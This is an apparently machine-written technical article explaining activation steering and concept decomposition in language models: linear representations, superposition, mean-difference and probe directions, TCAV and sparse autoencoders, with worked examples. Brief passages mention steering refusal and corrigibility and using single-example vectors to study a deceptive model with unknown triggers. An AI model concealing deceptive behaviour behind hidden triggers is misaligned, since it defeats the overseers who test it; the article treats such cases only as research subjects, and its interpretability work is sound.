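# Decomposing neural network activations into concepts to explain and steer models

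## Activations, concepts and directions

Methods that decompose activations into concepts aim to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A network processes an input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each position in the input. Each of these lists is an activation. Researchers treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

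People can't interpret an activation vector directly. The methods rewrite it as a sum of directions, each meant to represent a concept, which is something a person can recognise and name in an input or output, such as sarcasm or the Golden Gate Bridge. If the decomposition is correct, an engineer can see which concepts are active on a given input, and can strengthen or remove one while the model runs to change its output without changing its weights. The evidence is uneven on how much of the computation the named concepts account for and how reliably such interventions work.

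The idea comes from two earlier lines of research. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vectors a language model had learned for single words supported a kind of arithmetic. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen", as though one fixed direction led from male words to female ones. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on such analogy tests but below 30% on a larger benchmark. The other line of research was on image networks, where researchers labelled each unit by matching it to the image regions that activated it, such as a beak. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) explains that this proved too simple because networks spread information over many units.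 Two later methods, Net2Vec and TCAV, instead represented each concept by a list of weights, one for every unit in a layer, and such a list is a direction.

### What a transformer computes at each position

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how they process text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number; "cat" might be 1777. It then uses a lookup table to turn each number into a vector, and adds information about the token's position in the text.

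This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer then does two things. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, and its second part, a small network known as an MLP, processes each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that both parts treat the stream in the same way: they read from it through a linear map, compute something, and add the result back. Nothing overwrites the vector. After the last layer it is simply

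*final vector = starting vector + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of the last layer*

What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

One more linear map turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each logit is the inner product of the final vector with a fixed vector for that token. The inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. A standard function converts the logits into probabilities, the model picks a next token, perhaps "sleeps", and the process repeats on the longer text. A normalisation step also rescales the stream before each read, which makes the algebra slightly more complicated without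 changing the overall process.

At the end of the network, each possible next token corresponds to a direction by construction. It is much less obvious that concepts in earlier layers should also correspond to directions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis that it does hold has become a common working assumption. Lee, Canby and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. In symbols, if concepts 1 to *m* are present in an input with strengths *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, and each has its own direction *a*, then the activation *h* is

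*h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ

Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), distinguishes two properties of linear representations. First, concepts combine by addition, so the activation for a text that is both French and sarcastic contains the French vector plus the sarcasm vector. Second, the length of a concept's vector represents its intensity, so a more sarcastic text has a longer component in the same sarcasm direction. One can measure a concept's strength by projecting the activation onto a unit vector in its direction. Linearity describes only how the network stores concepts, and the computation that detects sarcasm can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

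*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect networks to store concepts linearly. A typical layer starts with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored concept in one step, while any other format would take several. This makes linear storage plausible but doesn't prove it. The formal results that Lee, Canby and colleagues review apply only to the last layer, just before the linear map to logits. For the middle layers, where steering for sentiment works best, the support is empirical.

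A 2024 post by Smith, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, drew the distinction that most people now use between two forms of the hypothesis. Under the strong form, all features are linear directions; under the weak form, some are. "Feature" in these debates means any property that a network represents. In work with learned dictionaries, it means one unit of the dictionary, which has a direction, and a strength on each input. Whether that unit matches a concept needs testing.

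The strong form of the hypothesis looks false. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes a plane rather than a single line. A point in that plane can still add to everything else in the activation, so Olah, like Engels and colleagues, thinks additivity still holds and matters more than one-dimensionality.

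The weak form has the opposite problem, because hardly any result could count against it. Evidence for one concept in one model does not carry over to another concept or another model. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity is meaningful only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the test data. Their best example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello. A probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from activations, could tell black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers instead trained a linear probe to tell "my piece" from "your piece", its accuracy was 99%. The first result alone would have looked like a credible counterexample to linearity.

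Even if linearity held throughout a network, two problems would remain. Smith points out that linearity is logically independent of interpretability, so a network might store information in directions that correspond to nothing a person can name. Sums also don't preserve order. The vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" add up to the same total whether the dog or the man does the biting, so a network needs another mechanism to represent relations between concepts. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this problem.

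### Superposition

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron can't simply be read as one concept. This is true even in MLPs, where applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately somewhat encourages concepts to align with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such pressure, because one could rotate it, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates.

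The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three concepts can be represented in two dimensions by directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The inner product of any two of these directions is −0.5. We can read a concept by taking the inner product of the activation with that concept's direction and setting negative results to zero, as a common type of neuron does.

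| Present at strength 1 | Activation | Raw readings for A, B, C | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, the readings are exactly right. With two, each appears at half its true strength. With all three, the activation is the same as for an empty input. The false contributions are called interference, and they are unavoidable when three concepts are fitted into two dimensions.

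The picture also explains polysemantic neurons. The second coordinate rises with B and falls with C, even though B and C may be unrelated. Steering toward one concept can also affect others, since adding one unit of A to an activation lowers the raw readings of B and C by half a unit each.

Storing more concepts than there are dimensions works well only when the concepts are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this by training tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. They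 added that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Higher dimensions are far roomier than the plane. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out what that room is worth. Let *b*ᵢ be the vector that a linear probe uses to read concept *i*. Its reading is then

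*z*₁⟨*b*ᵢ, *a*₁⟩ + *z*₂⟨*b*ᵢ, *a*₂⟩ + … + *z*ₘ⟨*b*ᵢ, *a*ₘ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Ideally the term for concept *i* itself has a factor of 1 and all others have 0. If at most *k* of the *m* concepts are present at once, about *k*² log *m* dimensions suffice to come close to this, and one cannot do much better. A nonlinear decoder needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*). Storage is therefore cheap in the total number of concepts and expensive in the number present together, at least if the next layer has to read them linearly.

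The same formula implies that *b*ᵢ gives a good reading of concept *i* only if it is nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' storage directions. It need not point along *a*ᵢ, so the best vector for detecting a concept can differ from the right vector to add when strengthening it.

A neuron may serve many concepts because of superposition, but also because the concepts share a property. For example, a unit for "red" can respond to both red cars and red apples. Anthropic calls this second kind of sharing composition, and describes a trade-off between composition and superposition, since they differ in how they generalise and in what later layers can linearly compute from them.

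### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Steering means changing activations while a model runs in order to change its output. The simplest method replaces the activation *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a concept direction and *α* is the steering strength. Prompting changes the input text, while fine-tuning changes the weights through further training and so alters the model for every later input. Steering changes neither, and it ends when the operator stops adding the vector. According to Braun, steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, takes little compute to run, and can be combined with prompting.

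Because the stream is additive, the extra vector becomes part of the input to every later layer. Adding it just before the logits shifts each logit by an amount proportional to *α*, ignoring normalisation. If it is added in the middle of the network, it passes through many nonlinear steps first, so doubling *α* need not double the effect. The linear representation hypothesis doesn't guarantee a proportional effect, because it only describes how activations store concepts, and training may have produced later layers that respond nonlinearly to what is stored.

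### Reading, use and control

Three claims are easy to confuse: that one can read a concept from an activation, that the model uses the concept, and that changing the concept changes behaviour as intended.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls a signal weakly decodable if a probe detects it on inputs similar to the probe's training data. The signal is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after the experimenter alters the inputs in ways that ought to change the answer. A probe can pass the first test by detecting something that merely correlates with the concept.

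Even a probe that passes both may be reading information that the model never uses. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such signals epiphenomenal. Detecting them requires an intervention such as ablation, which removes a direction or feature from the activation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies ablation to a probe for true and false statements. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into dictionary features and ablated different sets of them. Ablating features chosen with their activity taken into account flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as ablating the features closest to the probe's direction, so closeness to that direction was a poor guide to which features the model used.

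A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the test itself may be at fault. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a direction separated true from false perfectly, yet adding it in small doses, up to 8.6% of the activation's typical length, had no consistent effect. However, the unsteered model never answered truthfully in those trials, so the test could have detected only an increase in truthfulness. The problem is clearer in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026). Before steering a model's reasoning, the experimenters checked whether their method could change the answer at the point where the model was about to give it. It did so in none of 400 items, and they declared the steering result uninterpretable. That seems right, because a method that never changes the answer cannot show that the model doesn't use a concept.

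Successful steering can also mislead. Suppose that adding a vector reliably makes a model refuse requests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) accepts that this identifies a way to control refusal, but not that the model has an internal refusal variable that it uses when nobody is steering. Supporting that further claim would require evidence that the vector keeps working on quite different inputs, that it affects little other than refusal, and that interventions on it combine with the rest of the computation as they would if the variable were real.

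## Finding a direction for a named concept and using it to steer

The most direct way to find a concept direction is to choose the concept first. A researcher collects examples that have it and examples that lack it, runs the model on all of them, and records each one's activation at one layer and token position. The researcher then gets a single direction from the two sets of activations, usually by subtracting one mean from the other or training a linear probe. A third method uses gradient descent, rather than a comparison of examples, to search for a vector that makes the model produce the desired text.

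### Difference in means

Let *μ*₁ be the average activation of the examples with the concept and *μ*₀ the average of those without it. The direction is

*v* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀

This method needs only labelled examples and ordinary runs of the model. If the examples come in matched pairs, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that the result is the single shift that minimises the average squared distance between each shifted negative activation and its positive partner. Minimising this distance doesn't guarantee that the model's output will change as intended.

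The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the sarcastic examples are also longer, the vector contains length as well as sarcasm. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found this problem in Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model. They compared questions about real entities with questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The activations for the two kinds of question were perfectly separable, yet adding the mean difference made the model refuse less and fabricate more. They concluded that the vector had captured differences in prompt structure.

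A mean is fairly stable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted a direction to each half of a dataset and compared the two by cosine, which is 1 when directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. For one model on English text, the cosine was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights. On Yoruba text, the cosines were 0.11 and −0.02, so neither method found a reproducible direction. The ranking might change at another layer or with different probe settings.

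### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a score *w*·*h* + *b* and labels the concept present when the score is positive. Logistic regression, the usual training method, adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels as well as possible, and *w* then serves as the concept direction. Braun points out that this method uses every training example, not just the two averages, so it can separate the groups better.

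The two methods can give different directions because a good detector has to discount variation that is unrelated to the concept. Suppose activations with the concept average (4, 1) and those without it average (1, 1), so the mean difference is (3, 0). Suppose also that within each group the first coordinate has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so they tend to rise and fall together. The Fisher discriminant, a classical formula for separating two groups, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix Σ:

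*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) = (3, −3)

At a convenient scale this is (1, −1), which means "first coordinate minus second". The subtraction cancels noise that the two coordinates share. The gap between the groups is still 3, but the variance within each falls from 2 to 1, so (1, −1) is the better detector. But adding it to an activation would also lower the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept.

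When activations have thousands of dimensions and there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) instead, where *I* is the identity matrix. A large *λ* gives the mean difference, and a small one gives more weight to the covariance. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best *λ* for detection differed from the best *λ* for steering in all three of their models. The angle between the directions depends on the data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the cosine between the mean difference and the logistic regression direction for compassion was 0.98 in one model and 0.99 in another. For honesty, whose groups overlapped more, the cosine was 0.80 in one of these models.

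It is easy to get high probe accuracy and to read too much into it. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a probe with 4,096 dimensions fit 26 magnitudes perfectly at every layer, so its fit could not be used to choose a layer. Chance is also often the wrong baseline. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) instead compares its probes with a classifier that uses only surface features of the input. The best probe scored 0.97, which was 17 points above that classifier but much further above chance.

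### Vectors optimised by gradient descent

Optimisation starts from the wanted output and works backwards. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts a vector *z* so that adding it makes a target text more probable. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Nishant Subramani and colleagues did this for single sentences in a small version of GPT-2. For a sentence with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, they maximised

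log *p*(*x*₁ | *z*) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *z*) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *z*)

Later methods train the vector on many responses, because a vector that reproduces one sentence is not yet a concept direction. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes two training objectives. One makes responses that express the concept more probable, and the other is a preference objective that also uses contrasting responses. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly flips the vector's sign during preference training so that subtracting the vector produces the opposite behaviour. The objective in *Why Steering Works* (2026) rewards a gap between wanted and unwanted responses only up to a set margin. A second term keeps both kinds of response probable, to limit the model's loss of general usefulness.

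Optimisation can find a steering vector without a contrasting dataset, and even from a single example. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that this matters for a deceptive model, because researchers may not know which inputs trigger the bad behaviour and so can't collect examples of it. However, training has to pass gradients back through the model, and results vary considerably with the chosen example. As with any steering method, a vector that works may not be one the model uses on its own.

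### Testing a classifier's sensitivity with TCAV

Researchers can also use a direction to test a model without changing its behaviour. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for image classifiers. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a user gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

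For an image *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the activation at that layer and let *g* be the rest of the network, which turns the activation into the zebra logit. The sensitivity of that logit to stripes is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = lim [*g*(*f*(*x*) + *εv*) − *g*(*f*(*x*))] / *ε* = ∇*g*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*  as *ε* → 0

The gradient ∇*g* lists how fast the logit changes with each coordinate, so *S* is the slope of the logit along the concept direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which *S* is positive. A score of 0.9 means that for 90% of these images, a tiny step towards stripes would raise the zebra logit. The score doesn't depend on how steep the slopes are. A variant in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) averages the slopes instead.

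Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. At one layer of an image network, this test ruled out a spuriously high score for "dotted" on zebras.

They also tested the method in a case where they could partly check the answer. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. They measured how much each network relied on the picture itself by its accuracy on pictures without captions. TCAV's results were consistent with this measure for the two classes they reported. For cabs, the picture outweighed the caption in all four networks, and for cucumbers the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable. By contrast, 50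 people who judged the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, were right 52% of the time, about what guessing would give.

TCAV can give misleading scores when concepts are correlated. In *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, Gupta and Narayanan (2024) describe a dataset in which vertical lines are one colour and horizontal lines another. A network that classifies only by orientation will still get a high TCAV score for colour. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) also note in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that a positive slope does not establish that a concept is necessary or sufficient for the prediction. The slope describes only the effect of an infinitesimal step, so finding the effect of a larger change requires making that change.

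### Three interventions

Let *u* be the concept direction at unit length. The inner product *h*·*u* is then the component of the activation along it, and there are three standard ways to change that component:

- Adding: *h*′ = *h* + *αu*
- Fixing at a value *c*: *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u* + *cu*
- Ablating: *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

The difference between the earlier group means, (4, 1) and (1, 1), is (3, 0), which is (1, 0) at unit length. If the model produces the activation (3, 4) and no later layer changes it, a token with output weights (0.5, −0.2) has a logit of 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.7.

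| Intervention | New activation | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Add 2 units | (5, 4) | 1.7 | +1.0 |
| Fix the component at 4 | (4, 4) | 1.2 | +0.5 |
| Ablate | (0, 4) | −0.8 | −1.5 |

A rise of 1.0 in the logit multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7 against any token whose logit stays the same.

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the concept it already contains. Adding 2 to a component that is already 5 gives 7, which may be far beyond anything the model normally produces. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation, because the same steering strength produces different amounts of the behaviour on different inputs. Setting the component to a fixed value avoids this, but someone has to choose the value.

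Ablation makes that choice implicitly, by setting the component to zero. But zero doesn't necessarily mean the concept is absent. In the example, activations without the concept have an average component of 1, so ablation overshoots. Gupta and Narayanan describe another option, which moves the activation onto a probe's decision boundary. If the boundary is halfway between the two means, this sets the component to 2.5. An experimenter who reports removing a concept could reasonably have set the component to 0, 1 or 2.5.

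Canizales and colleagues define erasure as removing one concept while leaving all others untouched, but they acknowledge that actual procedures may disturb the others. This is hard to avoid when directions overlap. In the previous section's three-concept example, an activation containing only B is (−0.5, 0.87). Ablating A's direction, (1, 0), changes it to (0, 0.87) and lowers the reading for B from 1 to 0.75, even though A was never present.

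### What later layers do to the change

The figures in the table are for a steered activation that goes straight to the output. Suppose instead that one later neuron computes max(0, first coordinate − 4) and writes its result back to the stream multiplied by (−3, 0). Adding 1 unit to (3, 4) gives (4, 4), the neuron outputs 0, and the logit rises by 0.5. Adding 2 units gives (5, 4), and the neuron writes (−3, 0). The activation becomes (2, 4) and the logit is 0.2, which is 0.5 lower than without steering, so doubling the strength has reversed the effect. A real model has thousands of such neurons in each layer, as well as attention, which carries the change to later tokens.

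Thresholds appear in practice. Galeone and colleagues steered Gemma to stop wrapping JSON, a data format, in code fences. They built the direction from the model's output weights rather than from examples, subtracting the vector for a fence from the vector for an opening brace. Every answer had a fence at strengths up to 2.5, and none did from 3.5 on. The switch is abrupt partly because a small change in logits can alter which token is most probable.

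### From activation addition to contrastive activation addition

Subramani and colleagues had needed a separate optimisation for each steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) replaced the optimisation with a subtraction, in a method called activation addition. The method takes a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads them to the same number of tokens. It runs the model on both, subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, multiplies the result by a coefficient, and adds it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. When the pair was "weddings" and a blank prompt, GPT-2-XL produced wedding-related text more than 90% of the time with steering at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering.

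This is a difference in means with one example on each side. It takes minutes to try, but any quirk of either prompt becomes part of the vector. Turner and colleagues report that they tried various prompt pairs to find ones that worked, and that the completions they display are the most compelling of three. Also in 2023, Li and colleagues combined two of the methods above to make models more truthful, using probes to choose which attention heads to change and mean differences to decide how to shift them.

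Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs instead of one. (Many later papers cite this work as Rimsky et al.) Each pair consists of the same two-option question, followed once by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter. For *n* questions, with the activation taken at the letter,

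*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*h*(question, behaviour's letter) − *h*(question, other letter)]

The question is identical on both sides, so most of what is specific to it cancels. The letters don't cancel automatically, because activations for "A" and "B" differ. The answer that shows the behaviour therefore has to be "A" about as often as "B", or the vector will partly encode the letter.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility, which here means a model's willingness to let people modify it. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 after adding the vector and 0.45 after subtracting it. They report that the method consistently steers all seven behaviours, but in their results for this model, the score for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, fell from 0.63 without steering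 to 0.60 when steered in one direction and 0.56 in the other.

### Choosing the layer, the positions and the strength

Researchers mostly choose the layer by trial and error. Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted each vector at every layer and found the largest effects at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the larger one. The wedding vector in GPT-2-XL worked best at layer 6. Intermediate layers are commonly thought to work well because early layers still process low-level properties of the text, while late layers are already close to producing the output. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), a direction for judging an answer correct worked as intended three quarters of the way through the model, but at nine tenths its effect had the wrong sign for one answer format.

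Trying many layers and reporting the best result makes the method look more effective than it is. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by its effect on their held-out test questions, which probably inflated their results somewhat. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem when choosing *λ* by selecting it on one part of the data and measuring the results on another.

Steering requires choosing which token positions to record activations from and which to change. Researchers usually record at the last token, because attention gives it access to all the earlier text. Methods differ more in which positions they change. Activation addition changes the start of the prompt, and contrastive activation addition changes every position after the prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) adds the vector at all positions, and *Towards Steering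 without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors for the prompt alone. Through attention, a change at one position can affect only later tokens.

Steering strengths are hard to compare across models because their activations differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per dimension, within a group of examples, of about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. The typical spread is around 0.1 for Llama and 60 to 80 for Gemma, so a step that is large for Llama would be tiny for Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express strength as a fraction of the activation's length, while *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* uses standard deviations along the direction.

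Large strengths also damage the text, so Panickssery and colleagues restricted their multipliers. A direction can appear to steer better only because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences, and compared directions only at strengths that produced equal changes. Directions matched on neutral sentences may still do unequal harm on the task itself.

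## Learning a dictionary of concepts without labels

All of these methods need a concept to start from, so they can't find one that nobody thought to look for. Dictionary learning starts with only the activations and searches for a large set of directions such that each activation is roughly a sum of a few of them. The directions are named afterwards. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to research on signals and images in the 1990s. For language models, the standard tool is now the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

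A vector with a few hundred numbers can't in general determine the strengths of thousands of concepts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that recovering these strengths is possible only because nearly all of them are zero on any given input. Even then, finding the exact answer is computationally intractable in general, so a sparse autoencoder computes a fast approximation.

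### Encoder, decoder and loss

Papers on SAEs usually write the activation as *x* instead of *h*. The encoder turns it into a list of feature strengths, *f*:

*f* = ReLU(W_enc *x* + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list has one entry per feature, and a feature is active when its entry is above zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features:

x̂ = W_dec *f* + b_dec = b_dec + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

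The columns of W_dec, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, are the dictionary. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares SAEs with 2,304-dimensional activations and dictionaries of 16,384 features, so each of an SAE's two matrices holds about 38 million numbers.

Each feature therefore has two vectors, a row of W_enc that detects it and a column of W_dec that writes it. They can differ for the same reason that a good probe can differ from a good steering vector, so Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the decoder's vector as the feature's direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, instead force the two vectors to be equal because they expect the direction that detects a feature to also define it. This halves the memory needed. It did not reduce performance on the residual stream,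 but it did somewhat on MLP activations.

Training minimises the loss

‖*x* − x̂‖² + *λS*(*f*)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many features. The number *λ* sets the trade-off between them. For *S*, Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. both use the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature strengths and falls smoothly as features weaken. Counting the active features, a measure known as L0, would be more direct, but a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the count, so gradient descent can't use it.

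The activations come from running the model on a large body of text, and the choice of text affects what the dictionary contains. In 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary trained on chat transcripts suited chat applications better than one trained on web text. Goodfire conjectures that many features that influence a chat model's style of response are active on special tokens that occur only in chats.

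### A worked example

Take the three directions at 120 degrees from the discussion of superposition, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), and use them as the dictionary. Let the encoder be the decoder transposed, so that each feature's reading is the inner product of *x* with its direction, and set all biases to zero. An input with A at strength 2 and B at strength 1 has the activation

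*x* = 2A + B = (1.5, 0.87)

The three readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and after ReLU they are 1.5, 0 and 0. The decoder returns (1.5, 0). B is missing because A contributes −1 to B's reading, which exactly cancels B's own contribution. The squared length of *x* is 3 and that of the error, (0, 0.87), is 0.75, so the reconstruction loses a quarter of the squared length even though the dictionary contains exactly the right directions.

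Training can reduce the error by adjusting the encoder's biases and weights:

| Encoder | Outputs for A, B, C | Reconstruction | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder transposed, no bias | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 1/4 |
| The same with a bias of +0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0 | (1.75, 0.43) | 1/12 |
| Rows (1, 0.58) for A and (0, 1.15) for B | 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | none |

Both improvements cause errors on other inputs. With the positive bias, an input that contains only A at strength 1 produces a reading of 1.5, and an empty input activates all three features at 0.5. The encoder in the last row is exact for any mixture of A and B but fails for a mixture of A and C. Training would favour it if A and B often occurred together. No encoder of this form can be right for every pair, because the three directions add up to zero, so a detector that doesn't respond to B or C can't respond to A either.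 In a space with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps are much smaller, but the same kind of error remains.

An algorithm that solved for all the strengths together would do better, because it would find the combination of 2 and 1, the sparsest one that reproduces *x* exactly. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods and chose the SAE partly because it handles very large datasets. They were also concerned that a stronger method might recover features from the activations that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, so the features it can recover are roughly those the model can access.

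Encoding errors carry over into steering. To steer with feature *i*, researchers commonly set its strength to a chosen value *c*, decode the result, and add back the reconstruction error so that whatever the dictionary missed stays in place. The steered activation is then

*x*′ = *x* + (*c* − *fᵢ*)*dᵢ*

In the example, the no-bias encoder assigns B a value of 0, although its true strength is 1. Setting B to 1 therefore adds one unit and raises its true strength to 2. Setting A to 0 removes only 1.5 of its 2 units.

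### What the L1 penalty gets wrong

The L1 penalty makes every active feature too weak. Suppose that one feature with a direction of length one accounts for the whole activation, at strength *z*. Training then minimises

(*z* − *f*)² + *λf*

and the minimum is at *f* = *z* − *λ*/2. If *λ* is 1, the best output for a true strength of 2 is 1.5, and a true strength below 0.5 gives no output at all. Researchers call this shrinkage. Gao and colleagues measured it by keeping the decoder and the set of active features fixed and then searching for better strengths. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the better strengths were larger on average.

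The penalty can also be lowered without using fewer features. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one. The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates, because two copies of a feature at half strength add as much to it as one at full strength. Goodfire often found such "echo" features, which respond to similar inputs. It frequently had to suppress several features to prevent a behaviour, although strengthening one was usually enough to produce it.

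Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the *k* largest readings and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the reconstruction error and nothing pulls the strengths down. In the same test, the better strengths were no larger on average than the ones TopK had produced. TopK also lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly, instead of trying values of *λ* until the number comes out right. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect number of active features leads to incorrect features. TopK doesn't remove the interference in the worked example, where the second-largest reading, B's, is zero.

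Another solution is to keep a penalty but base it on the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) does this with an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold *θ*. Readings below *θ* become zero, and readings above it pass through unchanged. Suppose a feature reads about 2 when its concept is present and up to 0.4 when it is absent. With ReLU, a bias of −0.4 would remove the false readings but lower the true ones to about 1.6. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.4 also removes the false readings but leaves the true ones at about 2.

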